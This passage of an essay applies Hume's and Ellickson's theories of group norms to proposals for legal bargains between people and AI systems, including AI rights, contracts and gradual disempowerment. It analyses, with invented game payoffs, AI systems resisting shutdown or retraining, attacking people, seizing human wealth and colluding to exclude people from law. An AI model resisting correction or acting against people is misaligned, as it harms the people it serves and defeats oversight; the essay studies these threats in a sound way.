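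He has one good reply, based on his own method of comparing rules by what they cost to run. Leaving her out saves the farmers 10 in all. If they would spend more than 10 on deciding who counts as permanently unable to work, and on the resulting quarrels, they would do better to help everyone. Eriksson similarly suggests that people may have evolved to feel they should share with the vulnerable because sorting the permanently helpless from the temporarily ill wasn't worth the attention it took.

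The reply fails when someone needs a lot of help. If the eleventh neighbour needs a morning from every fit person every week, each farmer gives 19 and gets back 18, so he would do better with no scheme. The help is worth so much to her that the total for all eleven is now 190, but no plausible saving on paperwork makes up for each farmer's loss. Some families and villages do look after such people for decades. Hume would attribute this to humanity, which seems right, but Ellickson leaves charity out of his theory and so cannot explain it.

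Hume also thought that the boundaries of justice widen with experience. A family makes rules for itself, several families join and extend the rules to all of them, and separate societies extend them further when they find it useful to deal with each other. An outsider with something to trade can become a member in this way. This doesn't help the creatures who cannot retaliate, because we could already take everything they had to trade.

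## Proposals to bring people and AI systems under shared rules

Today's AI systems are in much the same position as Hume's creatures, who are too weak to retaliate against people. Their owners may copy, alter or delete them at will. Some writers expect later systems to become so capable that people will be unable to retaliate against them. These writers have proposed laws and bargains to bind both sides, and each proposal makes an assumption about whether people and AI systems could belong to one group.

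### Who would be a member?

People who dealt regularly with AI systems would easily meet two of Ellickson's conditions for a close-knit group, repeated dealings and a known record. A person keeps one identity for life, so an AI agent could look up every bill she had ever paid late. She would find it harder to hold reciprocal power. A customer who dislikes a company's agent can complain or shop elsewhere, but that puts pressure on the company and may never affect the agent.

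An AI system may deal with the same person every day, yet it often remembers nothing between conversations unless someone saves notes for it. Its owner may also replace it. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it was retiring GPT-4o and three other models from ChatGPT. If a version behaves well for a year, its successor inherits that good reputation without having earned it, and customers can't be sure that it will behave the same way.

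When many copies of an AI model are in use, it is unclear whom to blame for misconduct. Suppose one of a thousand copies cheats a customer. If people blame only that copy, its owner can close it and start another, so the penalty is negligible. If they blame the model, all thousand copies lose business. A norm could therefore constrain a widely copied model more than it constrains a person, but only if customers know which model they are dealing with. They often don't, because firms put their own names on agents that run on another company's model.

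In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) suggest that AI copies with identical goals act as one decision-maker if they can coordinate. A crowd of AI systems might then amount to a single member of a group. But copies running on the same model can have different goals, as the rival halves of Wang and colleagues' boarding school did.

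AI systems also have some power. METR, which evaluates AI models, showed this in its August 2026 report on the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. But a system that can do damage still has little reciprocal power if its owner can switch it off the next day.

For now, AI systems are treated more like the rancher's cow than like the rancher. Salib and Goldstein mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer a discount the airline had not authorized. In such a case the customer holds the airline responsible, just as a Shasta landowner holds the cow's owner responsible. This works as long as the owner can control the system and pay for the harm it causes, but the system itself gains nothing by behaving well.

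### AI systems as outsiders

People seem willing to take advantage of AI systems that treat them well. In *Algorithm exploitation* (2021), Jurgis Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma with either a human or an AI partner. The players expected AI partners to cooperate about as much as human ones, so distrust can't explain why they cooperated less with the AI partners and exploited them more.

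A later study by Karpus and colleagues (2025) compared players in the United States and Japan. The Americans again exploited AI partners more than human ones, while the Japanese players treated the two about equally. The habit therefore depends partly on where people grew up, though two countries are too few to show which response is more common. Neither study shows whether the exploiters did anything wrong, since someone who takes points from a program may believe, perhaps correctly, that nobody has lost anything.

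Whether anybody has lost depends on whether AI systems have welfare, and experts disagree about what that would take. Salib and Goldstein describe one group of philosophers who think that having any kind of experience is enough to matter morally, and another who think a being must also be able to feel pleasure or pain. Others consider whether it has goals that events can frustrate. Scientists also disagree about consciousness. Some tie it to how information flows through a mind, others to a living body or to quantum effects in brain tissue, and a few think it is an illusion. An AI system might qualify under some of these theories but not others.

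Ellickson's measure infers welfare from what members exchange and ignores their private feelings. It can't be applied to today's AI systems because they own nothing. When an agent buys a train ticket, the purchase is evidence of what its user wants. An AI system would need property of its own before its trades could be evidence of its own welfare, and even then they would show only what it pursues, not whether it feels anything.

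Including AI systems also raises the problem of how to count copies, because Ellickson adds up the welfare of all members. Suppose a norm reduces the welfare of each of 1,000 villagers by 10 units and raises the welfare of each copy of an AI system by 1. With 100,000 copies, the norm produces a net gain of 90,000 if each copy counts as a member, but a net loss of 9,999 if the copies count as one. If each copy counts, anyone who can make more copies can decide which norm is best for the group. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, mainly because large numbers of cooperating copies could overpower people. The effect of copying on the group's total welfare is another reason to oppose it.

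They also doubt that people will protect AI systems out of kindness. Many farm animals can suffer, yet factory farming is legal and common, and most consumers will pay little to prevent it. Proposals that depend on people giving something up are therefore likely to fail, so the most developed ones appeal to self-interest.

### One law for everybody

In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that people should want capable robots that settle disputes under a law acceptable to both sides. He compares this to choosing a country to move to, when people look for good trading partners and safety from theft and don't study what the inhabitants value. He disagrees with his students, most of whom told him in 2009 that they wanted weak, stupid robots that people could easily kill. He also disagrees with two dozen experts at a workshop around the same time, who were happy to have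 capable robots but thought it very important that the robots have the right values.

Hanson extends the comparison to a time when robots far surpass people. People would then be like pensioners who have retired abroad, with few skills to sell but able to live comfortably on their savings as long as the locals respected their property. He expects this to work if the robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people. A robot that robbed people would then weaken the law that protected its own property. But Hanson doesn't argue that robots would meet this condition, and they could instead keep a separate law for themselves that leaves people out.

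Hanson's preference for law has a practical advantage, because an outsider can check whether a system delivered what it promised much more easily than whether its values are good. The philosopher David Chalmers hoped instead for systems that people could prove would always have benign values and pass them on to their successors. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson says it is easier and safer for each older generation to pay the next to preserve particular loyalties. These contracts would have to hold after the older generation had lost its power, so they rely on the same law as the pensioners do.

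*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, by a blogger who had doubted Hanson, supplies some of the missing argument. A powerful AI system facing one person might gain by taking her property and replacing her. With many agents, though, law works as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to break the promise has to recruit a majority, measured by power, without anyone reporting the plan to the rest. Potential recruits also have to consider that once a majority has robbed one minority, it becomes easier to rob another, which could include them.

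The effect of the precedent is simple to calculate. Suppose people own a share *s* of all wealth, and equally powerful AI systems own the rest in equal parts. If the systems seize people's share at no cost and divide it, each system's wealth is multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). If the robbery also creates a chance *q* that the system will later lose everything in the same way, it gains on average only when

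(1 − *q*)/(1 − *s*) > 1, which simplifies to *q* < *s*.

If people own 5 per cent, robbing them isn't worth a risk of more than 5 per cent. So the less people own, the smaller the risk needed to deter robbery.

This argument is weak because *q* may be almost zero. If everyone can see a sharp line between people and AI systems, the systems can rob people and still trust one another not to rob AI systems. The blogger recognizes this danger and calls such a line a Schelling point, meaning an option so obvious that everyone can settle on it without discussion. For generations, American slaveholders relied on courts to enforce contracts among themselves, while the same courts treated enslaved people as property. Race gave slaveholders an obvious line, and most of them had little reason to fear being enslaved themselves.

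The blogger thinks that people would be safer among many kinds of robots and robot-human mixtures, with trade and friendship between humans and robots, because nobody could then say exactly whom the law should exclude. This is sensible but hard to arrange. If most AI systems are copies of a few models, a handful of decision-makers could agree to remove people's legal protection far more easily than millions could. They might not even need to agree, since some models in Chen's experiments learned favouritism just by reading about how other agents had behaved.

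### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. The proposal covers future systems that have goals their owners don't want, can plan strategically, and are roughly as capable as people, so that neither side could be sure of winning a fight. Under current law, a company that discovers such a system has good reason to shut it down or retrain it. The system has good reason to resist, and the government would side with the company. The company benefits from the shutdown, but the system might retaliate against anybody, so much of the risk falls on outsiders.

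The argument begins with a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs", with invented payoffs. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AIs down or retraining them. Each side expects an attack to settle matters permanently.

| | People attack | People leave AI systems alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI systems attack** | 1,000 each | AI systems 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI systems leave people alone** | AI systems 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

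Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000), so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both attack and end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI systems with legal penalties doesn't help, because they already expect to lose everything.

A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose it guarantees AI systems a payoff of 1,500 when they obey and people exploit them, which leaves people with 3,500. The systems then prefer obeying (1,500) to fighting (1,000), and people prefer exploiting them (3,500) to leaving them alone (3,000). Oddly, the resulting peace depends on the exploitation, because if people became kinder and stopped exploiting the systems, the systems would do better by attacking.

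The arrangement is also fragile. Obedience has to be worth more than 1,000 to the AI systems and exploitation more than 3,000 to people, so the two sides need more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both sides. AI systems would also have reason to doubt a promise that costs people money every time they keep it.

Contracts are different because they create value that both sides can share. Suppose a seller values her goods at 1, a buyer values them at 6, and they agree on a price of 3. Each ends up with 3. Without a contract, the buyer would gain by taking the goods without paying, and the seller would gain by taking the money without delivering, so they don't trade and each has 1. If a court makes whoever cheats pay damages, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the bargain. A contract *not to attack* would be useless, since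 a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce ordinary bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine.

Finally, Salib and Goldstein combine the two games. In each round, either side may trade for a payoff of 3 or attack for a single payoff of up to 5,000, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein ignore that most agents value later gains less than earlier ones, and say that accounting for this would generally only increase the number of rounds needed.

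That is true only for quite patient traders. As in Hume's problem, trading for ever is worth 3/(1 − *d*), which reaches 5,000 only if *d* is at least 0.9994. Parties who trade every day can meet this condition even if they discount the future by about 20 per cent a year. Parties who trade once a year would have to care about next year almost exactly as much as this one.

The same problem arises for an AI system that won't be around for long. A version that expects its owner to delete it after a year of daily trades expects a total payoff from trade of about 1,095 (365 × 3), so attacking looks better unless it cares what its successors get. The right to sue over destruction is therefore important to this proposal, although contracts get most of the attention.

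Even when trade is worth more than an attack, fear of the other side can be enough to start a fight, because the combined game is a Stag Hunt. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only when the chance of being attacked is below one half. If it is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five in six. Salib and Goldstein want governments to grant the rights early, while people could still dominate AI systems, because giving up an advantage is a convincing sign of peaceful intentions.

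They also argue, against what a reader of Ellickson might expect, that good norms between people and AI systems won't develop without a change in the law, because an economy full of AI systems would be too vast and impersonal. Judges would not enforce an AI system's contract against written law, even if doing so were wise, and companies wouldn't open bank accounts for obsolete models. This is a good argument, and Ellickson could accept it. The rights they propose are close to the basic rights that his theory takes as settled, so their proposal describes what has to happen before his hypothesis could apply to AI systems.

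### When people have little to sell

The argument depends on people having something that AI systems want. At first that could be land, energy or computers, but once the systems had bought what they needed, only human work would be left. Salib and Goldstein think such work could stay valuable even if AI systems did everything better, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it in an hour because half an hour of her time is worth $500.

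For AI systems, the result depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose a robot can repair a server using one hour of computer-chip time and 5 units of energy. A person takes all day and uses 20 units of energy, including food and heating, but no chips. The table shows what each repair costs under two invented sets of prices.

| Scarce resource | Price of a chip hour | Price of a unit of energy | Cost using the robot | Cost using the person |
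|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 | 1 | 105 | 20 |
| Energy | 1 | 10 | 51 | 200 |

When chips are scarce, the AI system hires the person and can pay her well. When energy is scarce, it does better without her because it has more valuable uses for the energy that keeps her alive. Salib and Goldstein admit that the system would then have a strong incentive to seize the energy and let people starve. They think a more capable system might escape the shortage by building fusion reactors, but this hope about technology doesn't follow from the game.

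Peace could also last while people's share of the world shrank. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, war would be worth 40 per cent to each, and both would prefer any peaceful division that gave them more. If AI systems instead had a 95 per cent chance of winning, war would be worth 76 per cent to them and 4 per cent to people. A peaceful settlement could then leave people with barely more than 4 per cent. People could refuse those terms, but by then their refusal would hardly matter to the AI systems.

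Salib and Goldstein propose attaching duties to the rights so that AI systems don't become that strong. The law might forbid systems from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight, and require them to report how they use their computers. Systems that broke these rules could lose money or the right to trade, with penalties much harsher than those for people. Governments could also prepare to disable the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that a takeover would deprive AI systems of something they value more than people do.

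These rules make sense if people can enforce them, but they conflict with the blogger's advice. Special duties, harsher penalties and a ban on reproduction would make AI systems a separate legal class, and such an obvious line might later make it easy to exclude people from the law. Giving people and AI systems identical rights would blur that line but remove the safeguards, so neither proposal deals well with both problems.

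Wealth might also make a dangerous system more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights, a system of moderate power would attack anyway, so at worst the rights delay the conflict. That follows if their first game is right, but they concede that the situation without rights might be a different game. If owners could usually correct a wayward system before it could resist, giving it property would create a new risk.

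### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose their standing without being attacked. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, a firm needs workers and customers, and even a harsh ruler needs enough people to cooperate. If AI systems gradually take over these roles, each replacement may look sensible to whoever makes it, but the institutions will have less reason to serve people.

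In Ellickson's terms, people would gradually go from being members to being outsiders as their reciprocal power declined, and nobody would have to expel them. A general strike is a serious threat to a government that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. If that share falls to 10 per cent because AI systems do most of the work, the government can wait out the strike, even though the strikers may have the same legal rights as before.

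One reply is that people can keep power without being useful. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote and own property, and governments in many countries treat them well. This is Hanson's picture of retirement, but it is less reassuring than it looks because pensioners have working children and most workers expect to be pensioners one day. Voters also need to organize, as Shasta's ranchette owners found.

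A different reply is that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026). If progress stopped for good while people still did much of the important work, they would keep most of their bargaining power. But Kulveit and colleagues say that people could lose their influence even without any single transformative advance. A temporary pause would only slow the process, especially if firms used the time to find more uses for their existing systems.

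Comparative advantage offers some hope here too, since people whose work is valuable can still make demands by threatening to withhold it. How much they can demand depends on how much others would lose if they stopped working. A few thousand people who maintain servers might bargain very effectively for themselves without helping anyone else.

Kulveit and colleagues call for more research, regulation and international coordination, and for ways to strengthen human influence. Timing matters for these measures, as it does for the rights Salib and Goldstein propose. A legislature that depends on wage taxes has good reason to guarantee people a share of what AI systems produce, or to keep human officials in charge of the police and the courts. It would lose that reason once it no longer depended on those taxes.
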